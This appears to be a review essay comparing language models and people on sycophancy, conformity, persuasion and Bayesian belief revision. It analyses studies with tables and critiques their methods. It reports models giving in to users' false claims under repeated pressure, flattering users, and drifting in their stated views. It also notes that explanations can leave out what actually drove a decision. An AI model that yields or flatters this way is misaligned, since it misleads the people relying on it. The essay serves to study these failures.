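| Model | False claims, 5 turns | False claims, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The figures for false claims include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model did not answer correctly at first. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and slightly more prone to discouraging replies, so a model can improve greatly on its developer's own tests and still fail often under pressure.

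These rates can only rise with the length of the conversation, because each turn is another chance to give in. If every five turns had carried the same risk as the first five, GPT-5.6 Terra would have given in on 76% of the false claims and Claude Sonnet 5 on 93%. The actual figures are lower, perhaps because the questions on which a model gives in easily drop out first. Longer tests therefore find more failures, but most of these results do not show that a model becomes more likely to give in as the pressure continues. The two clear exceptions are GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes and Gemini 3.1 Pro on false claims. GPT-5.6 Terra never gave in during the first five turns but had done so on 10% of the questions by the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave in on 51 of the 100 claims in the first five turns and on 42 of the remaining 49 in the next five.

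Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own, although a human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed turns in which the model's reply gave in.

### The same requests for advice, answered by people

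Those tests had no human participants, but Myra Cheng and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Science*, compared eleven models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. According to Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), people approved of what the user had done in 39% of their answers, and the models' rate was 49 percentage points higher, at 88%. English-language news reports described the difference as "49% more often", which would put the models at 58%. Lee points out that the most agreeable model, a Llama, reached 94%, 55 points above people, so the higher figure must be right.

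This is a direct comparison, but *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) objects that such a gap may have another cause. Models and people often differ in their moral judgements, and a model with lenient standards would approve of the same behaviour whoever asked. We can distinguish leniency from sycophancy by having the other person in the conflict tell the story. A lenient model will still excuse the same act, while a sycophantic one will side with the new narrator. According to *PARROT*, models in ELEPHANT, an earlier test by Cheng and colleagues, often endorsed moral claims that contradicted each other. Leniency alone would not explain these contradictions.

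### Two weeks of real use

To test sycophancy with real histories, Jain and colleagues recruited 38 students at US colleges, who used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask. They sent 90 messages on average. The researchers then took ten stories from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" in which the community had blamed the writer. They rewrote the stories so that any student could have told them, and gave them to five models in four conditions:

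- No context: only the story.
- Synthetic context: unrelated chatbot conversations with no information about the participant, as long as the participant's own.
- Real conversations: everything the participant and the chatbot had written.
- Memory profile: a summary of the participant drawn from those conversations, with an instruction to personalise the answer.

GPT-4o classified the replies, counting a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no suggestion that the user had done something wrong. The first column of the table gives the rate without context, and the other columns give the change in percentage points.

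| Model | No context | Real conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Three models reacted much more strongly to a short summary of conversations than to the conversations themselves. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise had more influence than the information about the user. Giving the models the same summary without that instruction would test this.

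Some of the increase was unrelated to the user. Synthetic context raised agreement by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. Llama's figures are the least reliable because the researchers had to exclude the nonsense it produced with 55% of the synthetic contexts and 38% of the real ones.

More context about the user made no measurable difference to GPT-5.1's sycophancy, though with only 38 participants a small difference could have gone unnoticed. This does not mean the model was free of sycophancy, since it found no fault with the user in 41% of replies without any context.

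The test of perspective sycophancy, the tendency to reflect a user's views, had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain a policy on each of ten political topics, such as immigration, with and without the participant's conversations in context. Participants rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their own views. The conversations made a significant difference only when the model could also describe the participant's politics correctly. Explanations scored about 0.4 points higher with Claude and 0.24 higher with GPT-4.1 Mini when the participant called that description "very accurate" than when the model declined to guess.

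A correct guess is necessary partly because the experiment measures mirroring by how close participants rate an explanation to their own views. If a model mistakes a conservative for a liberal and slants its explanation to suit, it is mirroring the views it inferred. But the participant will rate that explanation as further from their own views, so it does not count as mirroring. The ratings also cannot show when mirroring becomes excessive, because none of these policy questions has a correct political slant.

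The participants were all students, and there were only ten stories. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of replies, so almost one in five of its verdicts may be wrong. Jain and colleagues also had to build their own memory profiles, because companies do not make their apps' memory features available to outside programs. This could affect the results, since *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) finds that the same models behave differently in an app and through a programming interface.

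### A matching profile or just a personal conversation

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated information about the user from personal conversation in general. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim that a model should not simply accept. They combined five subjects (facts, morals, the user's self-image, the user's work and the nature of AI) with seven kinds of pressure, two levels of stakes and three levels of openness to disagreement, giving 210 combinations.

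The messages did not clearly separate the kinds of pressure, which include flattery and hostility. Two automated judges recognised the intended kind in 75.7% of a sample of messages, but agreed that it was the main one in only 23.3%. Users' openness to disagreement had a clear effect. Without added context, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those from the most open users.

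Fourteen models then answered the same messages preceded by different texts. The table shows the average change in unwarranted agreement, in percentage points.

| Text before the message | Change |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same user | +6.97 |
| Profile of the same user, then their conversation | +3.53 |
| Profile of the same user, then a technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
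| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Technical conversation | −1.45 |

A profile affected agreement only if it described the user for whom the researchers had written the message. Personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from someone else. So there seem to be two effects, one from a match between user and message and a smaller one from personal conversation of any kind. The match may make a claim look better supported. For example, if a profile says that the user is a nurse, a doubtful claim about nursing may seem more credible than it should.

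The matching profile raised agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). The 14 included GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.1's resistance in the student experiment may not extend to its successor or to other ways of supplying a profile.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with software that stores and retrieves memories about a user. On questions that contained false facts related to the user's profile, Qwen3-32B's score for resisting sycophancy fell from 92.4 out of 100 without memory to between 52.1 and 59.8 with it. The software often retrieved memories that were irrelevant to the question.

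### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

A model's answers can also drift when nobody has expressed an opinion about the user's own life. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after a task. In some tasks, two models debated opposite sides of an issue, or one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade another with a technique such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy. In others, models read long political texts or researched political and historical figures on their own.

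The researchers measured both what a model said and what it did. For example, a model might say that it supports veganism and then have to book a restaurant with software tools. Choosing a vegan restaurant would count as acting on that view. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of stated views that changed, followed by the percentage of tool choices that changed. The persuasion column shows results for the technique of supplying facts.

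| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |

Grok 4, which was tested only with reading and research, changed 27.2% of its stated views after reading, more than any other model. The first two columns cover moral dilemmas and safety questions and the last two cover political questions, so the differences between the two pairs may come from the questions as well as the activity.

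After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated views more often than its tool choices, while Claude changed its tool choices more often. In a closer analysis of how persuasion affected these two models, stated views changed within the first few rounds, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on. A test that measures only stated views could therefore miss part of the drift.

### When a changed answer is a fault

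The percentages above do not separate good changes from bad ones. Changing one's mind about gun control after reading a good book on it is not necessarily a mistake, for a person or a model. For the safety questions, Geng and colleagues chose requests that one model accepted and the other refused. If a debate leads a model to refuse a harmful request it had accepted, that improvement counts as a shift, just as the reverse would. The percentages also include any answers that would have changed if the researchers had simply asked twice.

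Geng and colleagues tested whether a text's information or its general framing caused the shift by blanking out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. Grok 4's shift after conservative texts was 90.0% both with the full text and without the 200 closest sentences. They infer that the shift comes from the broader framing. However, the shift was also 90.0% when Grok read only the 50 closest sentences, so the relevant sentences were apparently sufficient, though not necessary. Blanking them out also leaves general arguments in place, such as a defence of tradition or limited government, from which a reader could infer positions on many specific policies.

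Better controls would vary the quality of the arguments. One group of runs would use the original book, another a text of the same length and tone that replaces the arguments with bare assertions, and a third an unrelated text. If the model learns in the ordinary way, its views should change a lot after the book, less after the assertions and hardly at all after the unrelated text. If the book and the assertions have the same effect, the model is responding to tone or topic. Giving the model texts from both sides, in both orders, would show whether it adopts the view it read last.

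It is easier to judge whether a model should have changed its answer when the right answer is known. In Tang and colleagues' test, simulated users argued for false claims, mostly with fallacies, so giving in to them was a fault. When an adviser's accuracy is stated, we can even calculate how much the model should adjust its answer.

### Conformity, ingratiation and persuasion in people

When Asch's participants compared line lengths on their own, they made mistakes less than 1% of the time. With a unanimous group against them, they gave the group's wrong answer in 36.8% of the critical trials. One opponent had hardly any effect, two raised the error rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, and larger groups added little.

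Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, replaced the lines in Asch's experiment with sentences that had a missing word. Six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, chose between words on their own, then again after reading that other participants had all picked the less popular one. Ten participants raised that word's share by 49 percentage points if the model sometimes chose it on its own, by 30 points if the model had never produced it but it had a similar meaning, and by zero if its meaning was very different. The effect levelled off at about five participants.

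These models followed a group when its answer was plausible and ignored it otherwise, whereas many of Asch's participants went along with answers they could see were wrong. The comparison is only an analogy, because no people took the word test. Choosing between two good words is also a matter of taste, so following the group does no harm.

Yielding to a group and yielding to one user are related but far from identical. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) measured both in 15 models and found that differences in one accounted for about 31% of the variance in the other.

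The human behaviour closest to sycophancy is ingratiation, which means flattering or agreeing with people to win their favour. Jain and colleagues note that people do it to gain approval, persuade others or build a connection. The advice experiment by Cheng and colleagues compares how often people and models agree, but it cannot compare their motives. Strangers who answer online have little reason to ingratiate themselves, and people would probably agree more often face to face.

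In 2016, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that a door-to-door conversation of about ten minutes made Miami voters' feelings towards transgender people warmer by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that the effect lasted at least three months. Geng and colleagues found that ten rounds of appeals to empathy moved GPT-5's agreement with a statement by 27.0 points on a 100-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 14.8. The topics, scales and persuaders all differed, so these figures do not show that models are easier to persuade than people. A fair test would be to give people the transcripts of the models' debates and ask them the same questions before and after.

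Lee describes an experiment by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic model left people more certain they were right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% without the sycophancy. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were keener to use it again, which gives them a reason to click the thumbs-up button.

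## How people and models revise a belief

For an adviser whose accuracy we know, Bayes' rule gives the exact amount by which confidence should move.

### How far confidence should move

Suppose you are choosing between answers A and B and are 80% confident in B. An adviser who is right 70% of the time then says A. Your confidence before the advice is the prior, and the confidence you should have afterwards is the posterior:

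P(B | says A) = P(says A | B) × P(B) / [P(says A | B) × P(B) + P(says A | A) × P(A)]

The likelihood P(says A | B) is the probability that the adviser says A when B is correct. The adviser is wrong 30% of the time, so if the adviser says A, the posterior probability of B is 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. If the adviser says B instead, it is 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%.

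Disagreement should therefore lower your confidence by 17 points, while agreement should raise it by only 10. Someone who loses more confidence after criticism than they gain after support is not necessarily biased. At 80% confidence, you expect the adviser to agree with you 62% of the time. Disagreement is rarer, so it has to move you further for the weighted average of the two possible posteriors to equal the prior: 0.62 × 90.3 + 0.38 × 63.2 = 80.

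The two steps are equal in terms of odds. Confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and this adviser's advice either multiplies or divides those odds by 7/3. The table shows the effect of the same advice at other starting levels of confidence.

| Confidence in B | If the adviser says A | If the adviser says B | Fall | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 70% | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | 63% | 90% | 17 | 10 |
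| 95% | 89% | 98% | 6 | 3 |

The rule also implies that you should switch to A only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than your confidence in B. In the example it is lower, so you should keep B but be less sure of it.

### How people revise

In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards studied belief revision with bags of poker chips. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and the other holds the reverse. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Each chip carries the same weight as the adviser in the example above, so the four extra red chips give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, that this is the mostly red bag, which is a probability of 97%. Edwards reported that people typically answer between 70% and 80%. Psychologists call this under-reaction conservatism.

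A formula from the economist David Grether measures it. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use it alongside several other models of human revision. For two possibilities it amounts to

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Bayes' rule is the case where α and β are both 1. If β is below 1, the person gives new evidence too little weight, and if α is below 1, they give the prior too little. In Edwards's problem the prior odds are even, so answers of 70% to 80% imply a β of about 0.25 to 0.41. An answer of 70% would be correct if the person had seen a single red chip instead of all 12 draws.

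People could also look conservative because they report a new belief only when the change would be large enough. Such a person would report no change after several small pieces of evidence, and then a large change all at once. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which studies people's beliefs about AI systems, includes this among its candidate explanations.

Conservatism is not universal either. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), participants followed clues that came with or without a story, and the estimates suggest that they reacted more strongly than they should have under Bayes' rule. An informative clue in that study should have changed the odds by a factor of only 1.5, compared with 30 for Edwards's whole sample. People may over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, in which case a single β can't describe how they update.

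People usually give their own opinion more weight than the advice they receive. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) had participants estimate the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's estimates and let them revise their own. Participants generally moved less than halfway towards the adviser's estimate, although the average of two equally informed estimates tends to be more accurate than either. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's.

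Beliefs can also outlast the evidence for them. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975) asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. The experimenters then told them the scores were unrelated to their performance. Participants given high scores still rated their own ability higher than participants given low scores rated theirs. By Bayes' rule, both groups should have returned to their original beliefs about their ability, because the scores carried no information about it.

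### Hiding a model's first answer

A person who has answered a question remembers the answer, so experimenters can't find out how the same person would have reacted to advice without that memory. They can find this out with a language model by deleting its answer from the context. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) built an experiment on this difference in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*.

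Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. In the second turn, the researchers either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". They also told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer, the opposite answer or "xx". This adviser was fictional, so the researchers could combine any advice with any accuracy. They calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities of the two answer tokens, rescaled to match how often Gemma was right.

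Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. After opposing advice, it did so in 85.0% of cases with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. The changes in the hidden condition are only loosely changes of mind, because the model had no record of its first answer, and some of them came from random sampling. When the answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence rose even though it had received no new information.

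The researchers ruled out simple copying by asking Gemma an easier question about which of two numbers is even. When they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they displayed its own answer. In a version of the latitude task, they also told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

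This is a strange way to treat evidence. Another model's answer should be more informative than a repetition of Gemma's own, because it might draw on information Gemma lacks. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. A simpler possible explanation is that speakers in the training text rarely contradict themselves without a reason, so a consistent answer is the more likely continuation.

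The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was from the Bayesian figure. A value of 0.10 means Gemma was ten percentage points too confident.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayesian updating requires after opposing advice, but only 1.10 times as far after supporting advice. Correct falls and rises naturally differ in size, but the ratios already account for this, so it cannot explain the gap. In the worked example, a fall 2.58 times the correct size would take confidence from 80% to about 37%, and the model would wrongly switch to A. The exact ratio is less certain than its direction, because averaging ratios gives a lot of weight to trials in which the correct change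 is tiny.

The confidence levels at which Gemma switched answers also show its over-reaction. When a 70% accurate adviser disagreed, an ideal reasoner would switch only if its own confidence was below 70%, but Gemma switched more than half the time until its confidence reached 96%. This threshold was 92% for a 60% accurate adviser and 77% for a 50% accurate one, even though advice that is right half the time on a two-way question gives no information.

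According to the prompt, the adviser had learned from the same dataset, so the two models might share mistakes. Shared mistakes would not justify an 80% confident model's over-reaction to a 70% adviser, because they would make both agreement and disagreement weaker evidence, and the correct changes would be smaller than those in the worked example.

When Gemma could see its earlier answer, as models can in ordinary conversations, its attachment to that answer roughly cancelled its over-reaction to criticism, and its average confidence after opposing advice was slightly too high. Its confidence in individual cases could still have been much too high or much too low. Kumaran and colleagues found the same two tendencies in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but the researchers could not measure its confidence. All of these models are now old.

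People show a similar attachment. Kumaran and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants first judged the general direction of moving dots and then estimated the exact angle, and their estimates leaned towards their first judgement. Gemma gives opposing advice too much weight, whereas people tend to discount advice. On Grether's scale, the fall from 80% to 37% corresponds to a β of about 2.3, compared with 0.25 to 0.41 for Edwards's participants. However, chips and advice are different kinds of evidence, and nobody gave people the latitude task, so only the direction of the effects is worth comparing, not their size.

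### The doctor and the nurse

Vitali and Banaji (2026) compared people and models on the same task in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a task from a 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues, and reanalysed the answers of 294 of its human participants. In the task, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. Participants estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery. The researchers could then use these figures to calculate what each participant's second estimate should have been under Bayes' rule.

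People's and models' posteriors both came close to the calculated ones, but their likelihoods were less similar. People tended to allow that some nurses perform surgery, while the models put the share at exactly 0% in at least 99% of responses. If no nurses perform surgery, whoever operated must be the doctor, so the posterior is 100% whatever the prior was.

The models often answered slightly less than 100%, which contradicts their own figures. The contradiction matters little in practice. Claude's median prior for the man was about 67%. If 30% of doctors and 3% of nurses operated, the posterior for a man who had operated would be

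0.67 × 0.30 / (0.67 × 0.30 + 0.33 × 0.03) = 0.95

Claude's median posterior was also 95% when it gave its likelihoods last. It may have rounded a small percentage down to zero.

When Claude gave its likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were 100%, which is probably the natural continuation for a model that has just written that no nurses operate. The order of the questions should not affect the probabilities. Vitali and Banaji measured the effect of order on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (every answer in one order is higher than every answer in the other). The effect was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people.

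The second half of the study tested how models and people judge others. Both first did a similar task about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated questions, they learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man more likely to be a doctor. They rated Person X's statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People gave median ratings of 3 to 4, GPT-4o gave 2 and Claude gave 1. Vitali and Banaji call this Bayesian hypocrisy, because the raters had just used the same kind of base rate themselves.

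The charge applies better to people than to the models. If no nurses operate, anyone who has operated is a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors and Person X is wrong. The models' low ratings for accuracy are therefore consistent with the figures they gave in the hospital task. With the invented figures above, the posterior probability of being a doctor would be 95% for the man and 83% for the woman, so Person X would be right. People who assume that some nurses operate are therefore criticising a conclusion that follows from their own estimates.

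Vitali and Banaji consider another defence, that raters suspect Person X of prejudice, and reply that each rater had just made an equivalent judgement. That reply does not address the zeros. The zeros do not explain everything either, since Claude gave the lowest possible fairness rating every time, and a judgement can be wrong without being unfair. Cao and colleagues also ran a version of the first task about CPR, which both doctors and nurses perform. Basing the Person X question on CPR would remove the problem.

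The models also disapproved more uniformly than people. People disapproved less in versions about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, and for construction workers their disapproval was no longer statistically significant. Both models disapproved in every version. In a game with imaginary money, Claude gave nothing to a Person X who favoured the man and 15 cents to one who thought the two equally likely. GPT-4o gave them 14 and 15 cents respectively, so its low ratings hardly affected how much it gave.

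### Evidence in a different order

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final answer, because multiplying the odds by the same numbers in any order gives the same product. Language models only partly meet this requirement. *Everything Is Prediction* notes that their predictions change when the examples in a prompt are reordered.

Cheng and colleagues tested this with trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A model acted as the court and decided whether to convict after each of three rounds of evidence. The evidence most favourable to the prosecution came either first or last. When instructed to follow Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of cases after the first round if this evidence came first, and in 21.9% if it came last. This difference is reasonable because the court had heard different evidence by that point.

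Cheng and colleagues report that every model they tested remained sensitive to the order of evidence, even when told to follow Bayes' rule. Order should have made no difference by the third round, when a model had received the same evidence either way. They suggest that models discount later evidence that conflicts with earlier evidence. But they also report that conviction rates dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, which seems inconsistent with discounting. They had no human jurors read the cases in both orders, so there is no human baseline for the size of the effect.

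They ran the experiment mainly to make models revise beliefs as people do, by putting formulas such as Grether's in the prompt. Larger models followed the formulas fairly well. When the prosecution's evidence came first, a rule that pulls every posterior towards a reference belief lowered GPT-5's first-round conviction rate from 87.0% to 26.1%. The context therefore partly controls how strongly a model reacts to evidence.

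Imitating a particular person is harder. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, and asked how new facts would change their views, such as camera footage being kept for only two days. When 13 of them answered again two weeks later, about 86% of their answers were close to the originals. GPT-4o scored 63% when it predicted people's answers from their interviews on the same topic, and 45% from interviews on a different one. Longer interviews did not help. So people seem to revise their views in fairly stable ways that a model cannot easily infer from what they say.

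### Teaching a model to revise

Models can also learn in training to revise their beliefs better. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights, learns which one the user wanted, and tries again, for five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a simulated user can have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, which gives 624 possible users.

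An ideal assistant starts by treating all 624 possible users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out the users who would have chosen differently. For example, someone who pays $750 for a four-hour direct flight instead of $100 for a ten-hour flight with two stops does not care only about price. The assistant then recommends the flight with the highest average value across the users who remain. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

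Human participants improved from 39% to 47% on a sample of 48 of the users. Llama 3 70B improved from 45% to 58%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. Smaller models hardly improved. People and models did the same task, and both learned too little from the user's choices, although some wrong recommendations could also have come from combining the preferences badly.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on example conversations in two ways. In oracle teaching, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In Bayesian teaching, the examples used the ideal assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

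| Model | Before training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The ideal assistant makes mistakes, but it is a better teacher than one that is always right. Its guesses depend only on what the conversation has revealed so far, and a model can learn that relationship. The right answer in an early round depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed, so a learner cannot work it out from the conversation.

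*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that models trained only on flight recommendations also became better at recommending hotels and real products from a web shop. The transfer to shopping is the stronger result, because nobody had an exact Bayesian solution for the models to copy. These are all recommendation tasks, however, so the result does not show that the models would handle an adviser's opinion or a medical test any better.

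### As Bayesian as its beliefs allow

A model could copy the ideal assistant's recommendations without keeping track of what the user wants. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the trained version of Gemma 2 9B with probes, which are simple formulas for estimating the user's preferences from the numbers inside the network. In the middle layers, the probes recovered probabilities for each preference that were fairly close to the ideal assistant's.

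The researchers then used these decoded beliefs to calculate the best flight exactly. The result matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 86% of the time, and the model's own recommendations matched it 84% of the time. In this sense, the model is "as Bayesian as its beliefs allow". Its choices are almost as good as they could be given what it seems to have inferred about the user, so most of its remaining errors come from those beliefs. After oracle teaching, the exact calculation matched 78% of the time and the model's own recommendations only 69%, so that model's beliefs contained useful information that its recommendations did not fully reflect.

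Decoding a belief does not prove that the model relies on it. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore altered the model's internal numbers to resemble those for a user with a different preference, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The model with Bayesian teaching scored 77% on this test, and the model with oracle teaching scored 52%, close to chance.

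The phrase is still slightly too strong. "Its beliefs" means whatever a simple probe can read, and a better probe might find more accurate beliefs that the model fails to use. The alterations also worked only when they covered many tokens and several layers, so the model does not look the belief up in a single place. But the experiment does show that training can change how a model represents uncertainty as well as what it recommends.

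### From a belief to a decision

Newer models do much better on well-defined problems. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) compared GPT-5 with people who had judged the chances of various results in the 2020 US election. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 100%, while people's often did not. Bayesian revision requires this kind of consistency, but consistent probabilities can still change too much in response to new evidence.

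Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models' beliefs and decisions separately. A model saw a table of past cases, estimated the probability of an outcome in a new case and, in a separate conversation, decided whether to act. If the penalty is 3 for a false alarm and 7 for a missed case, the model should act whenever the probability is above 3 / (3 + 7) = 30%. If the true probability is 25%, a model that acts because it estimates 35% has misjudged the probability, while one that estimates 25% and still acts has failed to apply its own estimate.

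On cases with at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors of either kind when they could reason first. With five features, errors appeared, mostly in the beliefs. Some of these errors may have been reasonable, because the prompt did not say how the features combine, and the measured error shrank when the researchers scored the answers under a different assumption. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose the action that fitted the probability only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the researchers supplied the probability.

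Sun and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on similar tables, weather forecasts and clinical notes. When they rewarded it for accurate probabilities, its probabilities became more accurate, but its decisions in separate conversations improved much less. Rewarding it for good decisions improved those decisions and left its probabilities almost as inaccurate as before. The improved probabilities helped its decisions more when it stated them and then decided in the same conversation.

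## Biases left out of the explanation

A loan officer's reason for turning somebody down may be sincere and true, yet leave out the factor that decided the outcome. Language models also give reasons for their decisions, either in the reply or in the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. To test whether these reasons include what influenced a decision, experimenters change one factor, see whether the decisions change, and check whether the explanations mention that factor.

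### Reasons people give

In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

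In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the related answer (here, the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

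People also attribute their judgements to factors that had no effect. The noise of a power saw outside the room made no detectable difference to students' ratings of a film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked to explain a choice work out what would plausibly have caused it, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than looking up the cause in memory. If so, an outsider should be able to guess the reasons about as well as they can. Nisbett and a colleague tested this with a job application and varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and said how each detail had influenced them. Observers who had not read the application guessed what the influence would be. The table shows the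 correlations.

| Judgement | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other judgements, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Each correlation covers only five details, so the exact figures mean little. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that participants did have some access to their reasons.

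Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that shoppers might deny an effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that researchers confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. On this view, a shopper could accurately report that she compared the weave and found the right-hand pair finer, without knowing that its position made it seem finer. The objection is fair, but a report that is accurate in this sense still doesn't explain why the right-hand pair sold best.

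### Switched photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to detect a false reason in a single case. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

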